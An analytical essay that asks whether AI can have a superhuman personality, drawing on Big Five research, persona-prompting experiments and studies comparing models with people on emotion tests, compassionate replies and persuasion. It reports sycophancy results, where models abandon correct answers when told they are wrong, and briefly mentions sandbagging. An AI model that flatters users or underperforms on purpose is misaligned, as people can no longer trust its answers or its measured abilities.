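# AI capabilities, human personality traits and the idea of a superhuman personality

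## Personality traits, abilities and the word "superhuman"

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. People differ in their traits, for example in how readily they talk to strangers or how promptly they pay bills. An ability is what someone can do when trying their best, and it has a standard of success, such as winning a chess game or producing a valid proof. Psychologists describe traits in terms of typical performance and abilities in terms of maximum performance.

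"Superhuman" is a term for abilities. Strictly, it means exceeding every human on a stated measure, as the chess program Stockfish does. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use it well beyond games. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the laboratory Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call current models superhuman "in many respects". People also talk every day with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and describe them with personality words such as "patient", "curious" and "eager to please". It is not clear what it would mean for a system to exceed every human in patience or curiosity, as Stockfish does at chess. Working that out takes some knowledge of how psychologists arrived at their list of traits.

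### From the dictionary to the Big Five

The most widely used set of broad human traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists started from the words in dictionaries rather than from a theory of the mind. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which assumes that a community's language will eventually have words for the differences between people that matter to it, and that the most important differences will tend to have a single word each.

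In 1884 Francis Galton estimated that one dictionary held at least a thousand words for character. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through the roughly 400,000 words in Webster's New International Dictionary and found 17,953 that describe what people are like or how they behave. They sorted these into columns, one of which held about 4,500 words for stable traits, such as "aggressive" and "sociable". Words for passing moods went into a second column, words that only judge a person ("worthy", "insignificant") into a third, and words for talents, such as "gifted", into a miscellaneous column. The trait column was thus meant to leave out abilities and plain praise. The sorting was unreliable, since outside judges who repeated it agreed with one another only about 47% of the time.

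In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced a list of personality terms to 35 by merging near-synonyms and grouping the rest. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, two US Air Force psychologists, asked officers to rate one another on those terms and found five dimensions in the results. Warren Norman found the same five in 1963, and Lewis Goldberg coined the name "Big Five" in 1981.

The step from 35 terms to five dimensions is factor analysis, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a few hundred people rate an acquaintance on five words: talkative, outgoing, lively, careful and organized. "Talkative" correlates with "outgoing" at 0.56 and with "lively" at 0.48, while "outgoing" and "lively" correlate at 0.42 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). "Careful" and "organized" also go together, but neither has anything to do with the other three words. The simplest factor model writes each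 rating as

rating = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is one hidden number per person, the loading is how strongly a word tracks that number, and the remainder is what is specific to the word. If the scales are standardized and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two words equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for "talkative", 0.7 for "outgoing" and 0.6 for "lively" reproduce all three correlations (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). One number per person therefore accounts for the correlations among these three words, while "careful" and "organized" need a separate number. A psychologist reads the words and names the first factor extraversion and the second conscientiousness.

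With real ratings the fit is only approximate, and the researcher has to decide how many factors to keep. The method also uses only differences between people. If everyone in the sample were equally talkative, the word "talkative" would drop out of the analysis, however much they all talked.

Most researchers now measure the five traits with questionnaires, often by self-report. The sample items below come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection. Respondents usually rate from 1 to 5 how accurately each statement describes them, and the trait score is the sum or average of those ratings.

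| Trait | What a high score indicates | Sample item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | Imagination, curiosity, a taste for art and new ideas | "I have a vivid imagination." |
| Conscientiousness | Self-control, diligence, attention to detail | "I get chores done right away." |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, boldness | "I am the life of the party." |
| Agreeableness | Kindness, willingness to cooperate | "I sympathize with others' feelings." |
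| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, irritability and low mood | "I get stressed out easily." |

Each broad trait covers narrower ones, which psychologists call facets. The questionnaire that Paul Costa and Robert McCrae published in 1992 has six facets per trait. Those for extraversion are warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement-seeking and positive emotions. Two people can have the same extraversion score even if one is assertive and cool and the other is warm and unassertive.

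Models with a different number of factors are also defensible. In 2004 Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee published HEXACO, a six-factor model based on studies of trait adjectives in several European and Asian languages. It adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and it defines some of the other traits differently. A quick temper counts towards neuroticism in the Big Five and towards low agreeableness in HEXACO. Someone who is usually gentle but sometimes explodes could therefore seem more agreeable in the Big Five than in HEXACO, so a claim about agreeableness is incomplete without the name of the model.

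Critics of the lexical approach fairly object that everyday words record what laypeople notice about each other, and that some important characteristics take a paragraph to describe. Still, the scores reflect more than vocabulary. The evidence, all of it from studies of people, is that conscientiousness predicts job performance and success at school, neuroticism predicts self-harm, and roughly the same five dimensions appear in many cultures.

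### "Superhuman" as a grade of ability

The best-known early definition is by the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good needed the word "all" to argue that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is one of those activities.

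In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". Social skills are closely related to personality, but they are still abilities that one can exercise well or badly. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has no such list and describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* but dispute that intelligence forms a single scale.

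Neither Good nor Bostrom specifies what a tester should measure. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", comes closer. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. On the paper's scale, an "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a machine's written English only with that of fluent, literate adults. The top level, "Superhuman", requires outperforming 100% of humans. Stockfish is rated at this level for chess, and AlphaFold for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, is rated one level lower.

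It is hard to show that a system outperforms 100% of humans, because nobody tests everyone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then computing the percentage of adults the system beats. They stop at the 99th percentile. A system could also try to match the best score in the sample, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Another sample may contain someone better. Chess largely avoids this problem because a century of tournaments has found the strongest players, but most other areas have no tournaments.

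The entry *Superintelligent*, edited by Yudkowsky and others on the AI Alignment Forum, sets different thresholds. It separates "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) from "weakly superhuman" (better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time). Its highest level is "optimal", where doing better is impossible. Its example is tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player cannot beat a careful human, so no machine can be superhuman at it.

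Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding definition. To qualify as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system must outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. The researchers fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the human standard.

These definitions all assume that somebody can tell success from failure, but this assumption has limits. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 game-theory paper, acknowledges that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean in non-zero-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Its definition requires the machine to beat a representative rational player in at least one game and lose to that player in none. It also relies on opinion, because human experts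 must judge the machine's strategy to be no worse than average. Much of what people call personality shows in situations like these, such as sharing a flat or comforting a friend, where there is no score.

Burnell and colleagues explicitly distinguish what a system can do, which their tests cover, from "what it will tend to do", which they call its propensities and set aside. Their examples of propensities include willingness to take risks and manner of dealing with people. They think a human baseline can help here too, which seems right for describing a system. A study might find that a system takes more risks than 99% of the people in a sample. A score at the 99th percentile in arithmetic is an achievement, but this finding alone would only show where the system falls relative to those people.

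### How a language model comes by its manner

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing by many people. To predict well, the model has to continue an angry letter angrily and a textbook drily, so at this stage it can produce many voices and has no settled one. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations with a helpful assistant. People or other models then score its answers, and developers adjust it to make answers like the higher-scored ones more likely. This gives the model a typical manner, which might be polite and forthcoming. A company that builds a product on the model can also add instructions before every conversation, such as to be brief, be cheerful or play a pirate, and users can add their own requests. The character that the model presents as a result is its persona, and the same model can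 present quite different personas to two customers at the same time.

### Taking the claim apart

The claim that an AI system exceeds every human on a trait raises few problems when the trait is chess skill. A program can have chess skill, the program is a definite piece of software, and games test the skill directly. The rating scale has no upper limit, and winning is better than losing. When the trait is agreeableness, the equivalent of each of these points needs an argument.

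A trait has to apply to a system before the system can be called superhuman in it. A thermostat never worries, but people would not call it calm, because calm is a way of responding to things that could cause worry. Psychologists found agreeableness by studying how people differ from one another, so it takes further evidence to show that it describes anything in a language model.

It also has to be clear what has the trait. "The system" might mean the network after post-training, the product with its company's instructions, or the persona in a single conversation. Their traits can differ. A cheerful persona may disappear when someone edits one line of the instructions, which leaves it unclear whether the network, the product or only the persona was cheerful.

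The next requirement is a valid test, meaning one whose scores depend on the trait and little else. A person who agrees with "I sympathize with others' feelings" presumably remembers doing so, whereas a model may agree because assistants in its training conversations talk that way. Comparing models with humans also requires that the test relate to the trait in the same way in both groups, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Without it, a score of 45 may not reflect the same trait, or the same amount of it, in a person and a model.

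Even a valid test can't show that a system is more agreeable than every human if people can already reach the top of its scale. On a ten-item questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, the highest possible total is 50, and anyone who marks the top answer ten times gets it. A system can match that person's score but not exceed it, just as it can only draw at tic-tac-toe against someone who plays perfectly. Showing that a system exceeds every human requires a scale that extends above the highest human score, and some reason to think that the extra points still measure agreeableness.

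If "superhuman" is meant as praise, one direction on a trait's scale must count as better. Someone who immediately forgives every wrong and yields in every dispute may well score higher on agreeableness than a fair-minded friend, but is not necessarily a better friend or negotiator. If the word only means "outside the human range", neither direction has to be better, and a system more anxious than any person who ever lived would also have a superhuman trait.

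## Usual conduct and best performance

### Typical and maximum performance

People's usual conduct can differ a good deal from their best performance, and this is the first obstacle to calling a personality superhuman. In 1949 and again in 1960, the psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic exam, from tests of typical performance, such as a personality questionnaire.

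Suppose that over twenty ordinary workdays, Ana arrives on time eight times and her colleague Ben nineteen times. Their manager then announces that anyone who is late in the next twenty workdays will lose a day's pay, and both arrive on time every day. Ana's maximum performance equals Ben's, but her typical performance is far below his.

If someone asks Ana for 17 × 6, she scores only by working out that the answer is 102, and trying harder may help. If she has to rate the statement "I arrive on time" from 1 to 5, the accurate answer is about 2, and it is unclear what trying harder would mean. She could mark 5, but that would be false and wouldn't make her more punctual.

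This is why the comparison with chess doesn't apply here. When Stockfish beats a grandmaster, both sides have played as well as they can, so the result shows which of them plays better. For punctuality, we could compare usual conduct instead, and software would win easily, since an ordinary email program can send a message at exactly nine every morning for years. But that would only measure how often something happens on time. Ana had to get out of bed to be on time, which the program did not, and she still matched it for twenty days once she had a reason to.

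In people, usual conduct and best performance are only moderately related. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found that measures of people's knowledge, skill and ability for a task formed one factor and measures of their motivation another. The two factors correlated at 0.44, which means they shared about a fifth of their variance, so someone's ability is a poor guide to how motivated they are.

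### Personality as ability

Some psychologists have avoided this problem by treating part of personality as ability. Wallace made an early case for this in 1966, and in 1987 Delroy Paulhus and Carol Lynn Martin based a questionnaire on the idea, the Battery of Interpersonal Capabilities. It covers 16 ways of dealing with people, some pleasant and some not. A typical question is "How capable are you of being dominant when the situation requires it?" Respondents also rate how difficult they find the behavior, how anxious it makes them and how much they avoid situations that demand it.

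People who describe themselves as typically warm rarely describe themselves as typically cold, so ordinary trait ratings of warmth and coldness correlate negatively. But *Functional Flexibility* (Paulhus and Martin, 1988) reports that someone capable of warm behavior is about as likely as not to be capable of cold behavior too. Similarly, one person can be good at both dominant and submissive behavior, even though nobody can be usually dominant and usually submissive.

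This result may partly reflect how people rate themselves. If some respondents are more confident than others, they will claim more of every capability, which could hide a real opposition between warmth and coldness. Suppose each person's rating is C + W for warmth and C − W for coldness, where C is general confidence and W is how far they lean towards warmth. If C and W are unrelated, the covariance of the two ratings is the variance of C minus the variance of W. When people differ as much in confidence as in warmth, the covariance is zero, and two perfect opposites look unrelated. *The Interpersonal Circumplex As a Model of Interpersonal Capabilities* (Hofsess and Tracey, 2005) challenges the idea that capabilities are distinct from traits, using data from 206 college students and taking such a general factor into account.

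Still, the capability ratings reflect more than self-confidence. Paulhus and Martin combined all 16 ratings into an index of flexibility, which correlated substantially with how flexible peers thought the respondents were. The index also predicted psychological adjustment better than earlier flexibility questionnaires.

A more recent version of the approach covers the whole Big Five. In *Toward an Integrative Model and Agenda for Social, Emotional, and Behavioral Skills*, a technical report for the World Bank, Roberts, Soto and Napolitano contrast traits with skills, meaning what a person can do when the situation calls for it. They pair each of the five traits with a group of skills.

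| Trait | Corresponding skills | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | Social engagement | Starting a conversation |
| Agreeableness | Cooperation | Understanding another person's feelings |
| Conscientiousness | Self-management | Getting started on tasks |
| Low neuroticism | Emotional resilience | Calming down when anxious |
| Openness | Innovation | Working with abstract ideas |

A trait and the related skill should often go together, because people get better at what they do often and tend to do more of what they are good at. But a person can have one without the other. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a shy student who can lead a group when necessary. Conversely, someone may love telling jokes but tell them badly.

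It is less clear whether skills and traits predict different things in life. Klehe and Latham's results suggest that they do, at least at work, where ability and motivation both predicted how well people usually performed, but only ability predicted how well they performed at their best. Roberts and colleagues cite older research in which tests of people's capacity to be dominant or expressive predicted outcomes better than measures of their typical behavior. They expected skills to be the stronger predictor in general, but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this. Soto, Napolitano and colleagues (2022) then reported five studies with 6,309 people in *An integrative framework for conceptualizing and assessing social, emotional, and behavioral skills*, using a questionnaire on which respondents rate how well they can do each thing. They found that skills are distinguishable from traits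 and predict important outcomes. This supports treating skills as separate from traits, but doesn't show that skills generally predict outcomes better.

People who rate their own skills may be wrong about them. A performance test, in which people have to use the skill, would be closer to a chess game. Researchers have built some, including tests of emotional intelligence, but Roberts and colleagues note that the same person often scores differently on different days. In other tests, people choose the best response to a described situation. Scores on these tests tend to correlate with intelligence, which makes it hard to isolate the skill.

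The skills approach helps quite a lot with the question of superhuman personality. The meaning of "more agreeable than every human" is obscure, but "better than every human at calming an angry customer" is an ordinary claim about ability that a tester could check. The drawback is that this claim no longer describes what the system is usually like.

### Repertoire

The gap between usual conduct and capability is unusually wide in language models. Post-training gives a model a default manner, but it can write as a sulking teenager, a drill sergeant or a nervous clerk if a user asks. This suggests another sense of "superhuman personality", the ability to convincingly produce a wider range of characters than any human can.

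There is a reasonable case for calling a model's repertoire of characters superhuman. Repertoire is an ability, so it has a standard of success. Judges could read conversations without knowing who wrote them and try to identify the character, and a tester could count how many characters each performer gets across. Nobody would have to decide whether extraversion is better than introversion, because the best performer can do both. Range also appears to take people more effort than it takes models. An actor needs weeks to prepare a part, and a shy person may find chairing a meeting exhausting, whereas a model needs one line of instructions.

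In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate itself on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with scores from 1 to 5. With no character to play, it scored 3.45 on extraversion. Its score covered the entire scale, from 1.00 when they described it as extremely introverted to 5.00 when they described it as extremely extraverted. Its ranges on the other four traits were nearly as wide.

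But this does not show that the range is superhuman. Most people could also fill in a questionnaire as an extreme introvert would, and Fitz and colleagues did not ask any people to try. Staying in character for hours is a harder test. Fitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed an instruction less and less as a conversation went on, so a model might be able to take on more characters than any actor but be worse than many actors at staying in one.

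A more basic objection is that acting out a trait is different from having it. An actor who plays Iago every night does not become treacherous. A trait is by definition a lasting tendency, so we would judge his character by how he treats people offstage. On this view, a model that can play ten thousand characters is a very good actor, and calling that ability a "personality" adds nothing to the description.

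A defender could answer that psychologists in the ability tradition never required a person's default behavior to match their capability. Someone who is usually gentle but can be stern when a child runs into the road has a better-equipped personality than someone who can only be gentle. I think this is right about people, but it depends on the sternness suiting the situation. Paulhus and Martin require a flexible person to have both a wide repertoire and the ability to fit it to the situation. They also discuss kinds of variability that psychologists regard as unhealthy, such as the "social chameleon". In their data, people who saw their personality as dependent on the situation had lower self-esteem, and this tendency was unrelated to flexibility. A model that turns cruel because a user typed "be cruel" has shown a wide repertoire without showing that it can judge when cruelty is called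 for.

A superhuman repertoire of characters is a coherent idea, and a system could plausibly have one, but it would be an achievement in acting. Calling it an achievement of personality would require evidence that the system also chooses well among its characters when nobody tells it which to use.

### Whether a prompted trait changes what a model can do

If prompting a model to show a trait also changed behavior that the prompt did not mention, it would be harder to distinguish acting out the trait from having it. Fitz and colleagues looked for such effects in GPT-4.1, three versions of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek-V3. All five are much less capable than the models of 2026.

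The researchers adapted a method that Serapio-García and colleagues had developed for shaping a model's self-described personality with adjectives. For low conscientiousness, they told the model to match its responses to a description beginning "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". They wrote similar descriptions for high, medium and low levels of each Big Five trait, and a few that combined traits. Each model then took the same tests with and without the descriptions.

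One of these was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Another measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. After the model answered each factual question, the tester told it the answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded how often it changed its answer. The table gives both results as percentages.

| Model | MMLU, no description | MMLU, low conscientiousness | Changed answer, no description | Changed answer, low conscientiousness | Changed answer, low agreeableness |
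| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 | 67.8 | 9.5 | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8 | 69.8 | 79.2 | 87.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 83.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89.0 | 86.3 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 40.5 | 80.7 | 13.2 |

Low agreeableness had the most consistent effect. All five models gave in less often when the researchers described them as disagreeable. The effects of low conscientiousness varied much more between models. GPT-4.1 lost 16.8 points on MMLU and went from rarely changing its answer to almost always changing it. DeepSeek-V3 lost about one point on MMLU, and Llama-3-8B became slightly less likely to change its answer.

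GPT-4.1's score would fall by 16.8 points if it guessed blindly on about 28% of the questions and answered the rest normally. With four options per question, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the share of guessed questions would be 16.8 / (84.6 − 25). The drop is large, but the "careless" model still answered most questions correctly.

Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models respond more strongly to such descriptions because "smarter models are better actors", but their results don't really support this. The two models with the highest MMLU scores, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick, lost the fewest points when described as low in conscientiousness. A description of high neuroticism lowered the score of Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the five, by 11.7 points, while one of low conscientiousness lowered it by 4.6.

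The reporting is also inconsistent. The researchers sensibly repeated the comparison of high and low conscientiousness with different wordings and random settings, but they give two effect sizes for MMLU, 1.78 in the text of an appendix and 0.95 in a table. (The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.) I would trust the direction of the effect for GPT-4.1 but not its exact size.

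This seems to show mostly that models act out carelessness when asked to, rather than that traits affect capability. The words "lazy", "negligent" and "careless" come close to an instruction to do the test badly, and "unsure" is nearly an instruction to back down when challenged. If a teacher told students to answer an exam as a lazy person would, their marks would fall even though they knew just as much. In Cronbach's terms, the description turns a test of maximum performance into a test of how a careless character typically performs. Fitz and colleagues allow for this reading. They mention the risk of "sandbagging", where a system scores below its real ability, and write that their method does not imply that language models have personalities.

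The combined descriptions further support the acting explanation. When the researchers described GPT-4.1 as disagreeable, careless and extraverted, it rated its own conscientiousness at 1.17, almost as low as the 1.10 it gave under the careless description alone. Yet it scored 83.7 on MMLU, against 67.8 for carelessness alone. If low conscientiousness itself reduced the model's performance, the two MMLU scores should have been close. Carelessness may matter less when it is only one of three traits described, though the experiment can't show whether this is so. All five models scored slightly lower on MMLU when described as highly conscientious than when given no description.

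The extraversion result fits the acting explanation least well. The adjectives for extraversion include "friendly", "talkative" and "bold", none of which concerns accuracy. Yet all five models given this description scored between 3.1 and 9.4 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The models may have learned from human writing how bold, talkative characters speak, and that they are often careless with facts. That would still be acting, but it would go beyond following a list of adjectives. A lasting tendency would have to persist after the description was removed, which Fitz and colleagues did not test.

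## Social and emotional abilities on which AI has been tested against people

Researchers have compared language models with people at understanding emotions, comforting someone in writing and changing people's minds. All three are skills as Roberts and colleagues use the term. Headlines often say that AI "outperforms humans" in such comparisons, which may mean that a model beat the average person in a sample, experts, or everyone. Only a model that beat everyone would be superhuman.

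### Emotional intelligence tests

Ability emotional intelligence is skill at recognizing, understanding and managing emotions. Psychologists measure it with questions that have right and wrong answers. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the samples on which the tests' developers first tried them. The table gives average percentages, with the standard deviation of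 the human scores in brackets.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | The most effective action for someone who is upset | 52 (7) | 78 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | The emotion that a situation most likely causes | 60 (13) | 78 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | The two emotions that a character feels | 67 (18) | 85 |
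| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Helpful thoughts about one's own setback | 56 (11) | 86 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | How to deal with another person's emotion at work | 45 (18) | 75 |

These results support only the claim that the models are above average. On the Blends test, the models' average is one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores at least that high. The human samples were mostly students, with some university staff and paid online workers, so they are weak evidence of how a good therapist would score.

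The human average may also be a little low. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 online participants, who averaged 62%. On the STEM, the new participants scored 69%, compared with 52% for the original students. The shortened tests make the comparison rough, but the true gap between AI and people may be closer to 19 points than to 25.

The models may also have seen the questions in training, since the full lists for the STEM, the STEU and the Blends test are online. But the Regulation test's questions are protected by copyright, and the models scored highest on average on that test, so exposure in training is unlikely to explain the whole result.

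*Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, an earlier pilot study, found a much bigger lead for ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Both scored 97 on a test in which people describe how characters in a scene would feel. French men average 56.2 on it, with a standard deviation of 9.7, which puts the models 4.2 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a perfect bell curve, only about one man in 75,000 would do as well. However, a curve fitted to ordinary scores predicts the rarest ones poorly, and the comparison did not include people known to be good at describing emotions, so the result does not show that the models outscore everyone.

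It is also unclear what beating everyone would mean on a test whose right answers come from human judgment. Experts chose the correct answers on the STEM, so a counselor who disagrees with them loses a mark even if her advice is better. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people judged some of a model's "wrong" answers on the STEU and found some of them reasonable.

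A newer model does not settle such disagreements. *Granularity paradox* measured how far five people agreed when labeling emotions, then added GPT-5 as a sixth judge. Agreement fell slightly with three of the five sets of labels, rose slightly with one, and fell clearly with the last, from 0.44 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement scores can't show whether GPT-5 was wrong when it differed from the people or noticed something they missed.

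### Compassionate replies

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared how GPT-4 and human writers replied to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. In two of the four experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten online participants. In the other two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Another 556 people read the replies in pairs, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, and rated how compassionate each was on a scale from 1 to 5.

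In the first experiment with crisis responders, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the responders 3.47. Readers who did not know who wrote each reply preferred GPT-4's 74% of the time. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

This is some evidence for "above experts", but the experts were five people who normally help callers by telephone and here had to write. Readers found the selected amateurs no less compassionate, so the experts' training gave them no visible advantage in writing. The researchers also compared averages, so one of the five may have written better replies than GPT-4.

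Comparisons with doctors have produced larger gaps. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies of empathy, one of which found no significant difference. In the best known of these, by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. But the doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, probably in a hurry, and ChatGPT wrote much longer answers, so the study compared the doctors' typical performance with something closer to ChatGPT's maximum.

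The basic finding has held up with other models. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 posts from Reddit users seeking support. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues in which all 19 results favored AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

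An advantage of 0.54 standard deviations is useful, but it is far from putting AI "above everyone". If ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time. People wouldn't call a chess program superhuman if it lost roughly one in three games to ordinary players.

Gueorguieva and colleagues think the models do well because they have learned a formula that people like. They sorted the wording of each reply into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice, and looked for common sequences. A model typically restates the problem and tells the writer that their feelings are understandable, then gives advice and information. The best template the researchers found fitted 83–90% of the models' replies, and in those it accounted for 81–92% of the text.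 Human replies were more varied. In a second sample, 68% of Reddit users mentioned an experience of their own, which the models in the first sample never did. Someone who reads a single reply can't see that other people in distress get replies built the same way, so ratings of single replies may overstate how good the models are. Sycophancy may also raise these ratings, since readers can like a reply that merely agrees with the writer.

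The advantage is less dependable when people talk about their own lives. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next, and the human listeners were other participants. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen AI beforehand, even though the human listeners were untrained strangers and both models were newer than GPT-4. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a related split between the empathy people choose and the empathy they rate higher.

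### Persuasion

The best evidence that AI is above everyone in a social ability comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy, before and after a text conversation with a model or a person who tried to persuade them. They weren't told which it was. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

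Hackenburg and colleagues tried to get the best performance they could from the humans. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the top performers back. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. They offered prizes of up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

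The table gives the average change in agreement, in points, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

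The AI therefore beat the average of every group, experts included. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

That method pulls estimates for extreme individuals towards their group's average, which is reasonable when someone has had only a dozen or so conversations but could hide someone exceptionally good. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would pass an ordinary significance test. If everyone were exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16 such results, so these three are not evidence that anyone was better.

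It is reasonable to say that, in text conversations between strangers about policy, these models were more persuasive than anyone in the study. The researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. They did not test face-to-face conversation.

The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later,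 and the human persuaders' effect nearly disappeared.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing quickly rather than through charm. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way), and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

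A persuasive personality usually means a talent for convincing people more than others could with the same words. On this evidence, the models have no more of this talent than a well-prepared debater. They are superhuman in how much relevant material they can produce in 15 minutes, but few people would consider that part of someone's personality.

### From a compassionate reply to a caring disposition

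Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an empathetic response, and it wrote a good one. A compassionate reply shows that whoever wrote it can express compassion in writing but, like an actor's performance, does not show that the writer is compassionate.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that people with high trait empathy do not reliably express it well in conversation. A fluent reply may likewise come from someone who doesn't care much. People are also poor judges of how they come across. In that study, 87% of participants believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but language models' evaluations of their messages agreed in only 9% of cases.

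One reply is that observers never see anyone's compassion directly. They judge that a neighbor is warm from what she says and does, and it seems unfair to accept that evidence for her but reject it for a machine. Ovsyannikova and colleagues make a similar point when they describe empathy as happening between two parties rather than only inside one of them.

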